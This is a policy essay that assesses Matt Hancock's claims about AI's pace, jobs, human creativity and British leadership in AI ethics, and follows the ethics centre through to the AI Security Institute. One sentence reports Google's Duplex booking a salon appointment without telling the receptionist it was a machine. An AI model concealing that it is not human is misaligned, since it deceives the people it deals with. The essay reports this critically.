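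In June 2018 Hancock said that AI was exponential "by the fact that it learns for itself". This was a weak explanation, because giving the machine learning programs of the time more data usually brought smaller and smaller improvements. AI can only compound in his sense if it helps make better AI, which it barely did in 2018 but does now. The AI Security Institute found evidence that using AI in this way is speeding up its development, though it could not say how far this would go. In another sign of the pace, Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

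Hancock was right about AI, but for a reason that only became true later. His claim looks weaker when applied to technology in general, and delivery drones are one counterexample.

It also poses a problem for his views on regulation. If AI keeps accelerating, a regulator that learns from trials lasting several months may be studying products that are already out of date. In the June 2026 debate, the Labour peer Lord Watson of Invergowrie used almost the same line to argue for binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models.

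### Redeployment, not unemployment

Hancock made his fullest argument about jobs at the Future of Work Summit on 14 June 2018, during London Tech Week. He began with what economists call the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, so that every task a robot takes over leaves somebody with less to do. Hancock said that people create jobs and so does technology. When machines make something cheaper, people spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to produce.

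He then argued that businesses would adopt AI whatever the government wanted. He said the danger for Britain was adopting it too slowly, because the old jobs would go anyway and the new ones would appear elsewhere. The government had to support both the "disrupters" who build the new technology and the people whose work they disrupt. He admitted that the gains from technology come in the long term, while "we live our lives in the short term", and that a job years from now is no use to someone who needs one today. The aim was "redeployment not unemployment", a phrase he had used since 2017.

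He was vaguer about how to achieve it. His speeches mention coding lessons from the age of eight, free basic digital training and more advanced skills for those who could use them. He also praised the National Living Wage, but it does not help people who have lost their jobs, and the speeches offered little that a 55-year-old warehouse worker could rely on.

Hancock liked to illustrate the point with an ancestor, Richard Hancock, who by his account led a gang of a thousand Luddites in Nottinghamshire and was transported to Australia. The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. At CogX he said Richard had been "half right", because people hit by a big disruption do need looking after. A year later he joked that the family should have gone on a digital skills course. The first version was better history, because Nottinghamshire's Luddites were mostly stocking-makers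 who already worked on machines, and they were angry about low pay and shoddy goods as much as about new equipment.

He was also unfair to John Maynard Keynes, whom he listed in June 2017 among those who had wrongly feared for jobs. Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930, but he thought it would be temporary and would lead to a 15-hour working week. Hancock made a similar argument in a 2018 speech, when he welcomed a fall in average hours from 39 to 37.5 since 1995 as a benefit of prosperity, though Keynes had expected hours to fall much faster.

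The lump of labour fallacy supports Hancock's claim that machines do not have to cause unemployment, but it does not show that the new work will go to humans, because machines might do that too. Calum Chace, a writer on AI who also spoke at CogX, thought that between a quarter and a half of people could become unemployable, and he warned that automating thought is different from automating muscle. Hancock himself had said that AI might have a bigger impact than almost any earlier technology, yet he reassured people about jobs by pointing to those earlier technologies. He was still doing so as Health Secretary, when he joked about a ploughman, a lamp-lighter and a knocker-upper in *Britain has a bright future if we seize the potential of innovation*.

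The evidence so far mostly supports Hancock, with a worrying exception among young workers. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that employment had grown by 5.6 per cent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, against 9.5 per cent in the least exposed. The department thought the slower growth might reflect longer-term changes. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours in Denmark. But Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford (2025), using American payroll records, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady.

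"Redeployment" does little to help graduates whom no one hires, and it may not work for experienced staff either. A witness told a Commons inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that nobody yet knows whether companies will retrain their workers or replace them with people who already have the right skills. Employment figures also take time to collect, so they reflect the effects of weaker models than companies now use.

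Ministers in 2026 promised more than Hancock did. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, described the government's mission as helping people through the changes that AI "inevitably brings". In October Narayan pledged never to leave working people to bear the burden. He also discussed the Industrial Revolution, but he spoke about the children who worked in the mills and the early factory laws that failed because the state had no inspectors to enforce them.

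### What machines cannot do

Hancock's answer to the objection that machines might take the new jobs too was that some abilities would always belong to people. On 12 June 2018 at Createch, an event on technology and the arts, he said that robots would increasingly do "the boring stuff" but that machines could not replicate the creativity and ingenuity of the human mind. Two days later he said that machines would never be able to connect with people or have the "creative sparks" that make life worth living. His slogan was to automate work and humanise jobs.

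He gave no argument for the claim about creativity, and later evidence has weakened it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked people to tell poems by an early version of ChatGPT from poems by writers such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. The readers, mostly non-experts, did slightly worse than chance, and on average they rated the machine's poems more highly. Those ratings show what ordinary readers like, and a critic might well disagree. Ingenuity is easier to judge in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not, and AI models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

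The claim about human connection is stronger, at least for jobs. A patient may want a nurse to sit with them because the nurse is a person, however well a machine could talk, and better software need not change what people want from each other.

Artists and writers have had less protection than Hancock expected. In the June 2026 debate, peers complained that AI developers were taking creative work to train their models without permission or payment. Clement-Jones counted 274 commercial licensing agreements between content providers and AI developers, and argued that these showed developers could pay if the law made them.

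## The claim that Britain could lead in the ethics of AI

Hancock's interest in the ethics of AI began with the Data Science Ethical Framework, which he launched on 19 May 2016 as Minister for the Cabinet Office. It was a guide to the law and good practice for people in government who analyse data. Hancock wanted them to "feel confident using new techniques". One of his examples was scanning social media posts about sickness to predict where norovirus, a stomach bug, would spread next, before laboratories reported it.

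People who complain online about being ill probably don't expect the government to read their posts, even if doing so is legal. The framework was meant to help officials ask the right questions in cases like this. Hancock called it a first version, asked for help in improving it, and said that the biggest risk would be to do nothing. He did not yet say that Britain could lead the world in ethics. The government replaced the framework with a broader Data Ethics Framework in June 2018.

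### "No one else is doing that kind of thinking"

Hancock claimed in December 2017 that Britain could lead in the ethics of AI. The Conservatives had promised a commission on data ethics in their manifesto that year, and the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the November Budget. Two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy, had also called for a "stewardship body" for data, according to the Royal Society's *Prime Minister speech on national centre for ethical oversight of AI* (2018).

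On 12 December Hancock gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI alongside Lord Henley, a business minister. In UK Parliament's transcript, he said the government had looked around the world and seen gaps that nobody had filled. On the ethical framework for AI, he said, "No one else is doing that kind of thinking." At techUK's event the same week, he said that with the new centre "we are aiming to lead the world", Verdict reported.

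Part of Hancock's case was that companies did not want to settle ethical questions by themselves. A human driver about to crash swerves on instinct, but somebody has to decide in advance how a self-driving car will react. Developers had told him they would rather work to a framework than make such decisions. He found this reasonable because he thought society should make them.

He also thought people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it. When the Bishop of Oxford asked how the government would win public confidence, Hancock said winning it was at the core of the plan for the centre. At the Sector Deal launch in April 2018, he said the centre would make ethics and innovation "mutually reinforcing, not mutually exclusive".

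Hancock's claim about other countries was the weakest part of his argument. Germany had already begun to address the ethics of self-driving cars, his best example. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules for the cars, one of which forbids software to choose between potential victims by age or sex.

Ethics and innovation also conflict more often than Hancock allowed. In April 2018 the Lords committee recommended that nobody deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions, even if that meant delay. Ministers had to choose, and they leaned towards innovation. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) said that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development, and that transparency could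 be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances.

### A fertility regulator without the powers

Hancock wanted a body for AI modelled on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which oversees fertility treatment and embryo research. These technologies had great potential benefits but raised hard moral questions, and he credited the authority with leading the ethical thinking and making the public case. He wanted the AI body to include technical experts who knew what was possible and ethicists who understood what ought to be done.

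The authority also has legal powers. Under a 1990 Act, clinics need its licence to offer IVF, and scientists need one to work on human embryos. It inspects them and can take their licences away, and doing this work without a licence is a crime. Hancock's centre would have no such powers. It would recommend changes to policy, and he said that in this respect it was more like the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the government on areas such as transport and energy.

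One of Hancock's reasons was that the Information Commissioner already regulated the use of data, and every other regulator would have to understand how AI affected its own industry. He also wanted the centre to promote standards for sharing data, and thought that standards written by regulators become "crusty". Viscount Ridley, a Conservative on the committee, offered a further reason, which was that AI is used everywhere, like electricity, whereas fertility treatment is a single industry. Hancock called this point "mission-critical".

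Ridley was right, and his point is a good argument against making one body license all AI. It also weakens Hancock's analogy, because patients' trust in fertility clinics probably depends partly on inspectors' power to close them. A closer precedent is the committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which studied the ethics of IVF and embryo research from 1982 to 1984. Like the body Hancock was planning for AI, it could only advise, but Parliament later turned much of its advice into the 1990 Act. Hancock left open whether binding rules would follow for AI.

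The innovation foundation Nesta missed the difference when Theresa May spoke about the centre at Davos in January 2018, and described the centre as a body "to regulate artificial intelligence".

### Who said "ethical AI"

The slogan "ethical AI" came from people other than Hancock and May. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Theresa May wants UK to be world leader in ‘ethical AI’* puts the phrase in quotation marks, but the article quotes nobody using it. In the UK government's published text, *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (2018), May spoke of the "safe, ethical and innovative deployment" of AI. She wanted Britain to be a world leader in AI and in innovation-friendly regulation. She was more modest about ethics, calling the centre "world-leading" but giving it the job of working with other countries on "a common understanding".

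The BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* gives a stronger version of the claim, saying that May wanted the UK to lead the world in deciding how to use AI safely and ethically. The reporter may have been working from a briefing.

The Lords committee made the boldest claim. Its announcement in April, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, quotes its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, on Britain's chance to "lead the international community in AI's ethical development". The committee proposed five principles as the basis for a code that other countries could adopt:

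1. Developers should build AI for the common good.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to weaken people's privacy or data rights.
4. Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it.
5. It should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

The committee also wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical framework. Ministers replied that June with a list of what they were already doing and did not take up the idea. Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it was about the safety of the most powerful models.

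Hancock did not use the phrase "ethical AI" in his evidence to the Lords or in his speeches at the Sector Deal launch and VivaTech. He came closest when he opened a cyber security centre in London. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Integral to Our Economy & Society, says DCMS Secretary of State* paraphrases him as saying that people recognised the UK as a leader in the "development and ethical use of AI". In his June 2018 foreword to the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation*, he said the centre and the country had a real opportunity to "lead the global debate", a smaller and more realistic ambition than leading the world.

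### Three questions in Paris

At the VivaTech technology fair in Paris on 24 May 2018, Hancock said it was time to create "the laws and the norms" for AI, as earlier generations had done for the printing press and the motor car. He asked how people would know whether an assistant was human or AI, and what to do if algorithms picked up biases about gender and race. He also asked which decisions, "if any", an army could leave to an algorithm on the battlefield.

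He did not answer any of them. On the question about assistants, he may have been thinking of Duplex, a program Google had demonstrated two weeks earlier, which phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment without telling the receptionist that it was a machine. Other governments made rules on this before Britain did. California passed a law in September 2018 against using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

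Autonomous weapons were an early test of the claim to ethical leadership, and the government did badly. Hancock had told the Lords that existing humanitarian law was enough to regulate future weapons, and that UN talks were the right place to discuss them. But the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that hardly any weapon would meet it. The Lords committee said that most other governments used different definitions, and that Britain's definition limited its ability to act as "a moral and ethical leader on the global stage". The ministry replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

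In Paris, Hancock did not mention that people might lose control of very capable AI, or that criminals and terrorists might use AI for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. He had come closest at techUK, when he said people worried about AI "if it gets out of hand", without explaining the phrase. These worries were not obscure at the time. In February 2018 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere had published a long study of how people could misuse AI. Hancock also left out the power of the few companies that hold most of the data, though his department raised it in its consultation the following month.

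### The centre's money and powers

Verdict put the centre's budget at £75 million, confusing it with a separate sum. In the November 2017 Budget, the government announced both the centre and over £75 million for the recommendations of the Hall-Pesenti review, as a summary by the Campaign for Science and Engineering, CaSE (2017), shows. The centre's own budget was £9 million for the three years to 2020–21. Ministers gave the Lords the £9 million figure, and the trade publication UKAuthority also reported it. The separate AI Sector Deal came to about £950 million, roughly a hundred times the centre's budget.

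In June 2018 the government appointed Roger Taylor, who also chaired England's exams regulator, Ofqual, as the centre's chair. Hancock moved to the health department the next month, so his successor, Jeremy Wright, appointed the board. It included Robert Winston, a fertility expert, and the Bishop of Oxford, who had questioned Hancock about the centre in the Lords. Wright called the centre "a world-first" in a November article in Computer Weekly, *Putting the UK at the forefront of ethics and innovation in AI*. Singapore had named the members of its advisory council on AI ethics in August, though Britain had announced its plan earlier.

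Hancock had promised "leadership of communication", but Taylor was more cautious when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2019 (*Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). He had £2.5 million for the coming year, which he thought too little to make much difference to public awareness, so the centre would concentrate on listening to people.

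Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked what Taylor could do if a government department refused to cooperate. Taylor said he could only report the refusal. Jones described an ethics review of one police force's prediction software, in which the suppliers had called their algorithms commercially sensitive and the reviewers received heavily blacked-out documents. Taylor agreed that the centre would have to work with regulators that could demand the full versions.

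Hancock also said that almost every government in the world was thinking about how to govern AI, though fourteen months earlier he had told the Lords that nobody else was doing it. He credited Singapore's financial regulator with some of the most advanced thinking in its field and praised Canada's framework for governments buying AI systems.

### Advice instead of rules

In October 2020, Taylor made a good case for a body that only advises, in evidence that appears in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020). He said the law had real gaps, such as on social media, but that much more often a law existed and nobody quite knew how to apply it to AI. He gave the example of bias, which has many definitions, and any algorithm will fail some of them.

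Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which borrowers will default. It has two groups of 1,000 customers, with 500 future defaulters in the first and 200 in the second. In each group, the program catches 80 per cent of the future defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags really would default. However, it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 reliable people in the first group, or 20 per cent, and 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5 per cent. A reliable customer in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be turned down by mistake. When the groups default at different rates, no program that makes some mistakes can be equal on all three of these measures of fairness.

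A bank that wants to be fair has to choose between these measures, and good advice would help it choose. It would also help if a public body could take the blame for the choice, which is roughly what the makers of self-driving cars had told Hancock.

Taylor, who also chaired Ofqual, had recently been through a much more public argument about fairness. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. The algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level grades in England, and ministers abandoned it within days. Ofqual had been told to prevent grade inflation, and no formula would have pleased everyone. Still, its chair was the country's leading adviser on data ethics, so expertise in ethics was not enough to prevent the problem.

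Carly Kind, who directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, answered the case for voluntary ethics at the same hearing. She said that about 100 ethical codes had appeared since 2017 and companies' internal ethics processes had not been enough to hold them to account. In her institute's research, members of the public repeatedly said that their trust depended on outside oversight. She did not want to rush into legislation, but she thought that products such as facial recognition needed some independent check before anyone used them on the public.

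This is awkward for Hancock, because public trust was one of his main reasons for creating the centre. Kind's evidence is strongest against companies that regulate themselves, and the centre was at least independent of them. She also praised the ethics committee of West Midlands Police, an advisory body that includes members of the public. But the centre had to advise almost everyone, while that committee advises one police force and can see whether the force follows its advice.

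The centre's record suggests that advice can work, though slowly. In November 2020 it recommended that the government require public bodies to be open about the algorithms they use in significant decisions about people. The government published a voluntary standard a year later and told its departments in 2024 that they had to follow it. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the standard became mandatory. Departments began to publish more records the next month.

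### From ethics to security

In the 2018 consultation, the government promised to put the centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", which it called critical to the centre's independence and authority. Jones had already tried and failed to do this through the Data Protection Bill. Taylor supported the change in principle but told MPs that in practice it would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway.

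He was right about the board's behaviour but wrong about its survival. Parliament never passed the necessary law, so the government was able to disband the board in 2023 without anyone's approval. In February 2024 it renamed what was left, a team inside the new technology department, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name still reflected the aim of getting people to use AI but no longer included the word "ethics".

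By then the government was relying on another body, the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests AI for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and studies how people might lose control of AI. It grew out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million, about 11 times the centre's three-year budget. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In Paris, Hancock had raised one of those two issues but none of the dangers the institute works on.

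The AI Safety Institute gives Britain a much better claim to leadership than the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did. The United States announced a similar institute within days of Britain's, Japan and others followed, and several of them formed an international network in 2024. Although the institute can lead the world in finding out what AI can do, it has no more legal power than the centre had and cannot make a company hold back a dangerous model.

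Ministers' speeches changed in the same direction. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to make Britain a world leader in AI and said the government would test and understand the technology before regulating it. At a summit in Paris the next month, France and about 60 other countries supported a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security. Hancock had said of these technologies at VivaTech, also in Paris, that "we simply cannot work alone". By October 2026 Kanishka Narayan's theme was a "safer, more secure" Britain.
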